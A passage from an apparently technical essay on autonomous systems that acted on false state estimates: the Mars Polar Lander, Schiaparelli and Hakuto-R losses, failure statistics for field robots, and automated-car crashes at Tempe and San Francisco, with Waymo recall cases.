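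Shortly before the landing, more than 50 senior JPL specialists listed the ways the descent could fail, including a premature touchdown signal. According to the JPL board, the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. A test of the 2001 lander revealed the error after the loss. An engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early and released it, and the engines later shut down before the simulated landing.

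The board wrote that there was "little doubt" about the probable cause, but it could not rule out other causes without data from the descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists others the board considered plausible, including a landing site the craft could not survive and a heat shield damaged by a micrometeoroid. The tests show that the software would very probably have cut the engines if the lander was still working when it reached 40 metres.

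### Schiaparelli: an altitude below the ground

Schiaparelli was a European Space Agency (ESA) module built to demonstrate a landing on Mars. It transmitted data on its way down, so there is much better evidence of what happened to it. The times in the table below come from *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry board's report. The speed at parachute opening and some of the heights come from ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*.

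| Time on 19 October 2016 (UTC) | Event | True height and speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | parachute opens | about 12 km, 1,730 km/h |
| about a second later | rotation sensor reaches its limit | |
| 14:46:03 | front heat shield drops away | 7.8 km |
| 14:46:19 | radar switches on | |
| 14:46:46 | software accepts the radar despite a failed check | |
| 14:46:49 | module drops its parachute and rear shell | |
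| 14:46:51 | thrusters fire | |
| 14:46:54 | thrusters stop | about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | module hits the ground | about 150 m/s |
| 14:48:05 | planned landing | |

The rotation sensor was part of the inertial measurement unit, which measured the module's rotation and acceleration. The software added up the measured turn rates to estimate the module's orientation. When the parachute opened, the module swung about 2.5 times a second, faster than the sensor could measure, and the unit set a flag to report this. While the flag was set, the software calculated the orientation as if the module were turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate. The real swings went back and forth and largely cancelled out, but the software kept adding rotation in one direction. By the time the flag cleared, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

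The engineers expected the flag to clear after 15 milliseconds, which would have caused an error of only 3 degrees at an assumed 200 degrees per second. The flag stayed up for much longer, and nobody had measured how long it lasted when the unit was delivered. The board thought the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had cleared as expected.

The angle error produced a wrong altitude once the radar switched on. The software calculated altitude by multiplying the distance the radar measured along its beam by the cosine of the beam's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so in a simplified case, a correct range of 3.7 kilometres straight down becomes an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres.

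Each later test came out as it would for a module below ground. The estimated altitude was under the limit for releasing the parachute, so the module released it. The software was designed to stop the thrusters when the module's energy, a combination of height and vertical speed, fell below a threshold. At an estimated altitude of −3.6 kilometres, the module would have had to be falling at more than 160 metres per second for its total energy to reach zero, so the software stopped the thrusters as soon as it was allowed to. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, they fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the module switched on its ground instruments while it was still falling.

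The failure came from a wrong altitude estimate. The tests used suitable criteria for altitude and speed, and would have given the right results with the true altitude.

Once the radar was on, the software compared the radar's measurements with those derived from the inertial unit and detected that the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would mean a faulty radar. But the module couldn't land without its radar, so after the time limit the software used the radar's figures anyway. It left the estimated orientation unchanged, and so combined a correct distance with a wrong angle. Tolker-Nielsen notes that this orientation was impossible, because an upside-down module would not have received radar echoes from the surface.

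Preflight simulations did not reveal the danger because their parachute model left out the rapid changes in the parachute's area that occur at supersonic speed. In one simulated case the rotation rate exceeded 150 degrees per second, but the team considered the margin sufficient and did not study what would happen if the sensor reached its limit.

### Hakuto-R: a correct altimeter reading rejected

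The Japanese company ispace (2023) published its own analysis a month after its first lander crashed on the Moon. The lander began its descent from a height of about 100 kilometres at 00:40 on 26 April 2023, Japan time. On the way to its landing site in the crater Atlas, it flew over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the crater's rim, and its measured altitude rose sharply as the ground dropped away.

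The software compared each altitude measurement with its own estimate and rejected any that differed too much, in order to keep the lander stable if the sensor broke. At the cliff the difference exceeded the limit, so the software treated the sensor as faulty and blocked its data from then on. According to *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*, the computer relied instead on the altitude expected at that point in the mission.

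By the end of the planned braking, the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second, as it should have been before touchdown. Its estimated altitude was zero, but its true altitude was about 5 kilometres. At that speed it would have needed well over an hour to reach the surface. It ran out of fuel first and fell, and a free fall from 5 kilometres on the Moon ends at more than 120 metres per second.

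Hakuto-R fits the pattern of false completion less fully than the other two. Its software wrongly concluded that the lander had reached the surface, but kept the engines running instead of treating the landing as over. The fault is again a misreading, because the altitude was well defined and the sensor had measured it correctly.

The filter would have been sensible for a single bad reading. After the cliff, though, every correct measurement differed from the estimate by kilometres, so the filter rejected the only data that could have corrected the estimate. The outlier rule in Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's PR2 software has a similar weakness.

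The company had run many simulations, but they didn't adequately represent the terrain along the route. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129*, citing the company's briefing, that it chose the Atlas site only a month before the December 2022 launch. The company had tested extensively for an earlier site on a plain with no such cliff.

The failures of 2024 and 2025 seem to be different, because the altitude data were missing, noisy or late, and the companies didn't report software that took the lander to be on the ground while it was still kilometres up. Intuitive Machines' Odysseus came down in February 2024 without working laser rangefinders, because nobody had released a safety switch before launch, and it tipped over. Its successor, Athena, had a noisy altimeter and ended up on its side in March 2025. In June 2025 ispace's second lander got valid range readings too late to brake and crashed.

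### Checks between sensors, and what to do when they disagree

All three landers had correct evidence on board when the software went wrong.

| | Mars Polar Lander | Schiaparelli | Hakuto-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value the software relied on | one flag per leg | estimated orientation | estimated altitude |
| Correct evidence available | legs show no contact, radar shows 40 m | radar range of several kilometres | rangefinder's altitude |
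| Safeguard in the design | two readings in a row, and a sensor check | comparison of radar and inertial unit | filter against abnormal readings |

A single flag is the simplest of these designs and the easiest to repair. Schiaparelli's combined estimate is more dangerous in one respect, because every later test used it. The decisions to release the parachute and stop the thrusters both used the same wrong altitude, so the second test could not catch the error that the first had missed. Hakuto-R's filter rejected the sensor readings that could have corrected its estimate.

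When two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Schiaparelli's designers decided in advance to treat the radar as faulty, and Hakuto-R's filter treated the rangefinder as faulty. Physical limits are a better basis for deciding. Tolker-Nielsen's board recommended checks on orientation and on the sign of the altitude, which cannot be negative. It also proposed that the software compare measurements with the timeline predicted before the flight and reject any vertical acceleration greater than gravity.

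Similar limits would have helped the other two landers. Even in free fall, Mars Polar Lander needed about two seconds to cover its last 40 metres, so any touchdown signal just after the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres had to be false. If Hakuto-R had really been at zero altitude and still descending, its legs would have touched the ground almost at once, so every further minute without contact was evidence that its altitude estimate was wrong.

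Detecting the error helps little unless the software has another way to proceed. The Schiaparelli board thought a landing might still have been possible after the sensor error, because the radar could have supplied the module's orientation relative to the vertical. It recommended back-up modes for such cases. The JPL board asked for designs that continue critical activities under abnormal conditions, and for tests that inject faults. It also wanted the 2001 lander to transmit during descent, so that engineers would have data if it too was lost.

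One limit on the Schiaparelli board's list is that the altitude can't change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second. That is true, but a general rule against sudden changes would be close to the filter that made Hakuto-R reject correct altitude readings when its height above the ground jumped at the cliff. Negative altitudes are impossible over any terrain, but sudden changes can be real wherever the ground isn't fairly flat.

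## Field robots: how often failures are traced to sensing, planning or hardware

The lander investigations explain three crashes in detail, but three cases are too few to show how common such errors are. Roboticists have counted failures in rescue and military robots, at two robot competitions in 2015, and in an underwater research vehicle. Most of these counts sort failures by the part at fault, so they can't distinguish a robot that had wrong information from one that broke down. The exception is the count by the team that won the 2015 Amazon Picking Challenge, which attributed 13 of its robot's 35 failures (37%) to object recognition. A broader reading of the same failures gives 69%.

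Few of these machines represented their goals as logical formulas. People drove many of the ground robots by remote control, and the underwater vehicle follows survey lines that its operators choose. But they all depended on facts such as "the robot is at the waypoint" or "this is the ordered item".

### Ground robots that people drove

Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy studied robots for urban search and rescue and for the military. Their *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (2003) used two years of failure data from thirteen robots of seven models. On average, a robot ran for 8 hours between failures, and the robots were available less than half of the time. The platform (the vehicle itself) caused 42% of the failures of field robots, and the control system caused 29%. If both figures refer to the same failures, the remaining 29% covers everything else, including grippers, batteries,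 radio links and sensors.

Two years later, *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies covering 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV). One study dealt with the rescue work at the World Trade Center, one with the thirteen robots, and eight with field tests run by an office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. The average time between failures was now 6 to 20 hours. The main cause varied from study to study. Effectors (the moving parts a robot uses to act on its surroundings) caused 50% of the failures in one study, and the control system caused 54% in another. A single percentage for all field robots would therefore mostly reflect which robots were in the sample.

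In the master's thesis *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Carlson (2004) classified 44 example failures from 13 studies. Carlson gave the same range of 6 to 20 hours and explained that it depends on what counts as a failure.

Carlson and Murphy's scheme classifies failures as physical or human, and physical failures by subsystem, such as effector, sensor or power supply. Its sensor failures are faults in the device, such as a dead camera. The scheme has no class meant for cases where the camera works but the software misclassifies a shadow as a wall.

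Failures of remotely driven robots are also harder to classify because the operator does much of the perceiving. Carlson and Murphy list too little bandwidth for video among the common causes of failure. If the video freezes and the operator drives the robot into a hole, the operator has made a state estimation error by misjudging where the robot was, but anyone filling in the form would reasonably call it a communications problem.

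### The DARPA Robotics Challenge finals

In 2015 the US defence research agency DARPA held the finals of a contest in which robots had to do disaster-response tasks such as driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Many of the robots fell over. For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams to report voluntarily what had gone wrong, and also reviewed videos of the contest themselves. They had also competed, on the team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University.

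They did not calculate what share of failures came from each cause. They mainly found that operators made many mistakes. Each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Software bugs caused falls or poor performance for three teams, all of which had tested extensively on copies of the course.

Atkeson and colleagues trace only one fall at the finals to perception. The AIST-NEDO team's robot misjudged the ground level by 4 centimetres and fell as it stepped off the rough terrain. Atkeson and colleagues add that they and others often had this problem in an earlier DARPA project on walking robots.

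This doesn't show that perception mostly worked, because on most teams a person located the objects in the robot's camera images and laser scans. Many teams then had software refine the position. If the person picked the wrong spot, that was an operator error. Atkeson and colleagues thought that standard software libraries made it easy to get mediocre perception, and that teams compensated by relying too much on the operator. If the robots had needed to find the valve by themselves, some of those operator errors would have been perception errors, and there would probably have been others.

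The reports also leave out mistakes that the robot caught. During the rehearsal, Atkeson and colleagues' own robot was stepping sideways through a doorway when its protective head cage caught on the frame. The software was estimating the forces between the robot and its surroundings, and when the sideways force jumped, it kept both feet on the ground instead of taking the next step. According to Atkeson and colleagues, such monitoring prevented several falls, in practice and at the contest. The plan was based on a clear doorway, so this was execution monitoring of the sort that Shakey's builders wanted. Because prevented falls are not listed as falls, better monitoring means that fewer of a robot's wrong beliefs appear in its team's records.

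### Picking items from a warehouse shelf

The Amazon Picking Challenge of the same year is more useful here because the goal was simple and the judges could check it. A robot had 20 minutes to take twelve named items from a shelf and put them in a container. It had a list of the products in each of the shelf's twelve bins, but no information about how they were positioned. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of the 26 teams and a survey that 25 of them answered.

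Together, the robots picked 36 correct items and seven wrong ones, and dropped four. About one in six of the items they picked and didn't drop was therefore the wrong product. About half of the teams scored no points. In the survey, the teams ranked perception as the hardest of six aspects, slightly ahead of grasping and well ahead of planning and control. This suggests where the teams struggled, but Correll and colleagues didn't attempt to count failures by cause. They note that robots failed in many idiosyncratic ways. One team's planner chose a motion that wound the vacuum hose round the arm. Other teams had changed their software at the last minute, or hadn't modelled the lip of the shelf. The Duke University team taped an umbrella to its robot because the hall lights were interfering.

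Team K's robot was designed to identify an item after picking it up and put it back if it was the wrong one. It still ended up with four correct items and three wrong ones, the most wrong items of any team. Either the check accepted the wrong items or the robot failed to return them. If the check accepted them, its classifier, which used colour and simple image features, had misidentified them.

The best data come from the winners, a group at the Technische Universität Berlin. After the contest, Eppner, Höfer and colleagues rebuilt all five of its shelf arrangements and ran the unmodified robot twice on each, for 120 attempts (*Lessons from the Amazon Picking Challenge*). The robot was an arm on a mobile base, with a suction cup powered by an ordinary vacuum cleaner. It picked the correct item 85 times. The team sorted the other 35 attempts as follows.

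| What went wrong | Attempts | Cause the team gave | Remedy the team proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or wrong outline of the object | 13 | image features couldn't separate the objects in the bin | rule out physically impossible poses; weigh or look at the item after the pick |
| Large box or long brush stuck in the bin | 9 | no way to turn the object in the bin | motion planning |
| Small spark plugs missed | 9 | arm moved without feedback and drifted off target | steer the arm by camera |
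| Glue bottle knocked over, no time to retry | 2 | contact during the approach | notice the toppling sooner |
| Wire-mesh cup | 2 | too little surface for suction | add another gripper |

This does separate perception from planning. Object recognition accounts for 37% of the failures and the lack of planning for 26%. With only 35 failures, the true share for recognition could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 54%, even if the attempts were independent. They weren't quite independent, because each arrangement appeared twice.

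The spark plug and toppled bottle failures count as movement problems, but the team wanted to solve both with more sensing, so the boundary with perception is also unclear here. With the spark plugs, the arm was reaching for the wrong place. If those 11 failures belong with perception, its share rises to 24 of 35, or 69%. During the contest, the robot reached for the spark plug and picked up another product, the only wrong item in the winning run. The team attributed this to the arm's imprecision, but a judge could not have identified that cause by looking into the container.

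The conditions were also easier than in a warehouse. The robot had to choose only among the products known to be in the bin, and three of the twelve bins held just one. When the same product arrived in different packaging, the organisers let teams choose the version they preferred.

### 445 dives of an underwater vehicle

Sentry is an autonomous underwater vehicle that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution uses for deep-sea research. After every dive, its operators write a paragraph about the dive's purpose and what happened. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (2026), Thierauf and Scheutz analysed these reports for dives 300 to 750, about 5,400 hours of operation. Of the 445 dives they reviewed, 253 went as planned, 168 departed from the plan but still completed the mission, and 24 were aborted. At least one failure event therefore occurred on 192 dives, or 43%.

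Dividing the hours by the dives gives one dive with a failure event for every 28 hours in the water, and one abort for every 225. These intervals are longer than the ground robots' 6 to 20 hours but only loosely comparable with them. A dive with three failures counts once, which overstates Sentry's reliability, but a change of plan because of bad weather counts as a failure event, which understates it.

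Thierauf and Scheutz gave the reports to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and prompted them to assign each failure exactly one cause: hardware, software, environmental or human. Across 387 of the classification steps, the models agreed on 264 (68%), and the researchers decided the other 123 by hand. When a mission succeeded despite a fault, GPT-4o sometimes labelled the dive a failure while Claude labelled it a success. The researchers counted these dives as failure events if the mission had deviated from the plan.

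Agreement between two models doesn't show that a label is right, since both worked from the same paragraph. If the operators had misjudged a cause or never found it, neither model could have detected this. Thierauf and Scheutz acknowledge that finding the cause of a failure generally requires access to the running system.

The paper reports that hardware failures were the most common of the four causes and that no single cause accounted for a majority. It gives no percentages, but hardware's share must be between 25% and 50%, because the largest of four shares can't be below 25% and a share above 50% would be a majority.

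### What the counts record

| Study | Sample | Categories and shares | Who assigned the cause | Share attributable to wrong perception or state estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Murphy, 2003 | 13 ground robots over two years | platform 42%, control system 29% | the researchers | not recorded |
| Carlson and Murphy, 2005 | 10 studies, 15 models of ground robot | largest cause: effectors (50%) in one study, control system (54%) in another | the researchers, from the ten studies | not recorded |
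| Atkeson and colleagues | reports from many teams at the 2015 DARPA finals | no shares; major operator errors at each of the top six teams | the teams, and rival competitors watching videos | not recorded; one fall after a 4 cm error |
| Correll and colleagues | 26 teams at the 2015 Amazon contest | 36 correct items, 7 wrong, 4 dropped; no causes | judges scored the items | not recorded |
| Eppner and colleagues | 120 attempts by the winning robot, 35 failures | recognition 37%, stuck objects 26%, arm imprecision 26%, other 11% | the team that built the robot | 37%, or up to 69% |
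| Thierauf and Scheutz | 445 dives, 192 with a failure event | hardware largest, no cause in the majority | two language models, with the researchers settling disagreements | not recorded |

The missing entries don't mean that wrong perception was rare. Classifying failures by component suits people who maintain robots, because they need to know which part to replace. But wrong beliefs can come from a flooded sensor, a bug, a bad threshold or murky water, and a failure analyst records each of these under a different category.

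Thierauf and Scheutz mention two failures in Sentry's records that left the vehicle without a known position. In one, navigation sensors stopped giving reasonable data, so Sentry lost its position completely and the crew had to abort the dive. In the other, duplicate programs kept critical sensor data from reaching the navigation system. Both are failures of state estimation, but a broken sensor is classed as hardware and a duplicate program as software, so they are not counted together.

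The human class of failures also includes cases where the locations people had specified for collecting data were not the locations of scientific interest. If Sentry went to the specified points, it followed its instructions exactly, and the fault was in the goal rather than in its perception.

Records of automated-car tests come closer to separating sensing failures from planning failures, because some companies list perception and planning separately. In laboratory experiments with planners, researchers can know the true state of the world, so they can tell which of the robot's facts were false. On the sea floor, usually nobody is present to compare the robot's facts with the true state.

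### One event, several causes

Thierauf and Scheutz quote the report on dive 510, in which Sentry surveyed a site called Cathedral Hill, flying parallel lines 25 metres apart. The crew had attached a methane sensor to the outside of the vehicle, which created uneven drag. At speeds above 0.6 metres per second, Sentry was hard to control and wandered off its lines. It still covered all the planned altitudes and came back on time.

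This failure could fit several categories. The methane sensor caused drag, which suggests hardware. But Thierauf and Scheutz count a poorly tuned control policy as a software failure, and a controller that corrected for the drag would have held the line. It could also be a human error, because people chose where to attach the sensor, or a planning failure, because the crew solved the problem by planning the following surveys at 0.6 metres per second or less. Someone sorting the reports by keyword might well choose sensing, since the word "sensor" appears in the sentence about the cause, although the sensor's only problem was its drag.

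All of these descriptions are accurate. The label depends on which of several necessary conditions the analyst picks, and people tend to pick the one they would change. Eppner and colleagues have a similar problem with the spark plugs, where either a more accurate arm or better camera guidance would have helped.

The loss of Mars Polar Lander would be no easier to classify. The false leg signal could count as hardware, the uncleared flag as software and the uncopied requirement as human error, but a form that allowed only one cause would have recorded just one of these.

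The order of events can also mislead analysts about the cause of a failure. Thierauf and Scheutz discuss a sensor that always stops working partway through a dive. They suggest that a setting that switches the sensor off after a certain time may be a more reasonable explanation than the obvious one, that water pressure at depth caused a hardware failure. An analyst with only the written reports cannot tell the two apart, because the sensor stops in both cases. Recording several causes for one event would help. Their scheme allows one failure to have several conditions, but the prompt for the cause required a single word.

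### Failures that nobody notices

Failure counts include only failures that someone noticed. Carlson's thesis cites a study in which 94% of the failures stopped the robot's work until someone repaired it, and nobody overlooks a failure like that. But if a robot reports that it searched a room when it was in the room next door, the failure is logged as a success.

In the Berlin experiment, ten of the 95 items the robot picked were wrong. Eppner and colleagues knew this because they could compare each item with the order. The robot didn't weigh or inspect items after picking them, so it couldn't have detected these errors itself. Its own log would have shown 95 successes and 25 failures, a success rate of 79% instead of the true 71%. If all ten wrong picks came from the 13 recognition failures, which is plausible but which the team doesn't specify, the log would include only three of those,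 and the share of failures due to recognition would drop from 37% to 12%.

A count based on a robot's own reports understates false completions, in which the robot wrongly judges that it has achieved its goal. A stuck box or a lost grip interrupts the robot and shows up in the suction pressure, and missed completions are usually logged as attempts that ran out of time. But a robot that mistakes one product for another carries on and logs no failure.

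The contest rules did little to discourage wrong picks. A robot lost 12 points for a wrong item and earned 15 for a correct one from a bin with two products. Leaving the item alone scored nothing, so, ignoring drops and damage, a robot gained on average from an attempt whenever it was more than 44% sure that it had the right item (12/(12 + 15)). For the 20-point bins, 38% was enough. Both thresholds are far below the 95% that Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez used for their PR2.

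Correll and colleagues found that even the top teams' error rates were far from what automation companies expect. They suggested that a future contest could also score whether a robot detects and identifies its own errors, with a smaller penalty for those it reports. Judges would then have to count the errors a robot detected separately from those it took for successes.

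## Automated cars: perception faults in test records and two crashes

Companies that test automated cars in California have had to report their disengagements since 2014. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving, started by either the test driver or the car's software. The reports, which the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes every year, describe the circumstances of each disengagement. Some also name the part of the system at fault, so researchers have used them to estimate how often perception fails. Test cars covered more than 9 million miles on public roads in the year to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

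### Causes in the disengagement reports

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, analysed 5,328 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2016, in which cars from 12 manufacturers drove 1,116,605 miles in automated mode. The researchers scanned the reports into text, built a dictionary of phrases that indicate particular faults, and gave each report the fault tag that shared the most keywords with it. For example, "software module froze" counted as a computing fault and "didn't see the lead vehicle" as a recognition fault.

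Banerjee and colleagues attributed about 44% of disengagements to perception, 20% to planning and control, and 33.6% to computer hardware and software. These figures describe cars from a decade ago and probably cover far fewer cases than the full sample. The breakdown by manufacturer leaves out Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and GM Cruise, which filed 3,711 of the 5,328 reports, and the researchers excluded Tesla's reports because nearly all of them had an unknown cause. Weighting the other four manufacturers' shares by their number of reports gives 43%, 22% and 33%, close to the published figures. If the overall shares were calculated this way, they are based on about 1,430 disengagements.

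The share of faults attributed to perception also depends on how faults are classified. Banerjee and colleagues counted outside causes such as sun glare, rain and undetected construction zones as perception faults. They counted a failure to anticipate another driver's behaviour as a planning fault, although a car can only anticipate that behaviour if it has tracked the driver correctly.

Other researchers have ranked the causes differently. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a 2020 study by Boggs and colleagues that attributed 35% of disengagements to planning, 26% to hardware and software, 21% to perception and 7% to control. The DMV provides no list of causes, so each research team makes its own. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a machine-learning analysis of the reports, describes an earlier study of the 2017 to 2021 data that sorted causes into human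 error, system failure, surrounding vehicles and roadway failures, with no separate category for perception.

Even with an agreed list, the reports would be weak evidence about perception. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a company may log a wrong route as a planning fault when the planner was working from inaccurate sensor data. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) reports that test drivers started more than 80% of disengagements, because they felt uncomfortable or didn't trust the car enough. When a driver takes over as a precaution, nobody knows whether the car would have made a mistake. If a car misclassifies a pedestrian who never comes near its path, nobody takes over and the error isn't reported.

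California has dropped the disengagement reporting requirement under rules the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably. It is unclear whether that would include a car that misclassifies a pedestrian while all its components are working, as happened in Tempe, Arizona.

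### Tempe: a pedestrian whose class kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with a test driver in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had computed, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the results almost second by second.

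The software sorted detected objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to travel along the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, so it no longer had evidence of which way the object was moving.

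| Seconds before impact | Class of the pedestrian | Predicted path | In the car's way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | no |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | no |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | no |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | no |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane | no |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | no |
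| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | no |
| 1.5 | other | stationary | partly |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | yes |

The woman was walking steadily from the left side of the road towards the car's lane. Each time the software changed her class, it treated her as standing still. When a class lasted long enough for a new movement history to build up, the software combined that history with the goal for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would move along the left lane with the traffic. In both cases, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

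The woman was a pedestrian, but the predicate "this object is a pedestrian" was false in the software throughout. The car's motion depended on another predicate, "this object's path crosses mine", which was also wrongly false until about a second before the crash. The planner's rule was to change course or slow down if an object's predicted path crossed the car's, so until then the rule gave no reason to slow down, and the car kept going at about 45 miles per hour. At 1.5 seconds before the crash, the software planned to steer to the right of what it took to be a stationary object, but the woman was walking to the right.

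The software capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could increase. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour would need about 42 metres to stop within those limits, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. For the car to stop in time, the software would have had to predict the collision before it classed her as "other" for the last time.

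The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Correct classification might have saved the pedestrian, but only if it had been continuous. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes. This change would have let the software use her movement across the road even while it misclassified her. The problem was one of anchoring as well as classification, because the software had to connect new sensor readings with an object it was already tracking.

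Planning rules made the crash worse after the perception error had ended. When the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second to check the hazard and give the test driver time to act. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. A touchdown test that waits for several consecutive readings delays the response in the same way. The car covered about 19 metres during the delay. The software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, and in such cases it was designed to slow the car gradually and sound a warning instead of braking as hard as possible. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

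The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the test driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, rather than any of these software faults. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. The finding is consistent with the timeline, since the driver's job was to guard against software errors. But a tally that recorded one cause per crash would have put Tempe under human error and left out the software faults. The system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

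### San Francisco: a frontal impact recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from their reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He warns that the reports are partly redacted and that readers should assume both present the most favourable picture of Cruise.

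| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | robotaxi loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | she enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.3 | software classifies her correctly for the last time |
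| −0.25 | software commands steering and braking |
| 0 | robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | robotaxi starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | left front wheel spins |
| 5.8 | wheel slip puts the software into a degraded mode, and the robotaxi begins to slow |
| 8.8 | robotaxi stops for good |

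The robotaxi braked before the impact because it had detected occupied space ahead, although it was no longer tracking a pedestrian. Its software treated an unidentified obstacle as a possible person, which was more cautious than Uber's rule that an unidentified object mattered only if it was directly in the car's path. But the robotaxi braked too late to avoid her completely, which would have required braking when she entered its lane.

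After the impact, the software wrongly evaluated the predicate "this was a side impact" as true, although the front bumper had hit the pedestrian. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported Exponent's finding that this misclassification led the robotaxi to pull over. Pulling over was the right response to the type of collision the software had recorded. It clears the lane after another car has scraped the side, and it achieves what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that lowers the risk of a further crash. After a frontal collision with a person, the robotaxi should have stayed where it was.

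The software identified the type of collision from the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. The robotaxi's body was blocking much of the pedestrian from its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, so the software had her position wrong. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

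Another false predicate contributed to the dragging. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software failed to detect that the robotaxi was already in the lane next to the kerb. If it had detected this, it would have had less reason to pull over.

The software also had no fact for "a pedestrian is under the car". She had dropped out of its list of tracked objects, and it moved off as if nobody was there, in effect making the closed-world assumption. Koopman thinks this was unreasonable even with the available tracking, because a pedestrian who has just been hit a few feet away is probably still nearby.

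The robotaxi might have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped early because its wheel was slipping against her legs, which showed that the vehicle was not moving as commanded. This was execution monitoring by a sensor separate from the lidar and the tracker. It detected that the manoeuvre had failed but did not identify the cause.

Whether the fault lay in perception or in the rules is still disputed. In a November 2023 recall notice quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise attributed the unwanted pullover to its collision detection subsystem. Koopman places more of the blame on the design. The robotaxi moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before its remote operators had connected, and he argues that no car should move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person is clear, including anyone who may be underneath. That rule would have kept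 the robotaxi still even though it had misidentified the type of collision, provided its software treated a pedestrian it had lost track of as someone whose position was unknown, rather than as absent.

### Recalls for perception and for planning

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has reported faults of both kinds in recent recall notices filed with NHTSA. Its remedies have been software updates or limits on where its cars drive.

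| Condition | In the software | In the world | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lane may be too flooded to cross | true | true | slowed down and drove on |
| the freeway ramp is closed | false | true | drove past the closure signs |
| the car is in the way of a school bus or other priority vehicle | true | apparently false | drove past a bus that had stopped |

The flood case is a planning fault, so better detection would not have helped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and continued at reduced speed. Waymo first restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a final remedy for 3,791 vehicles.

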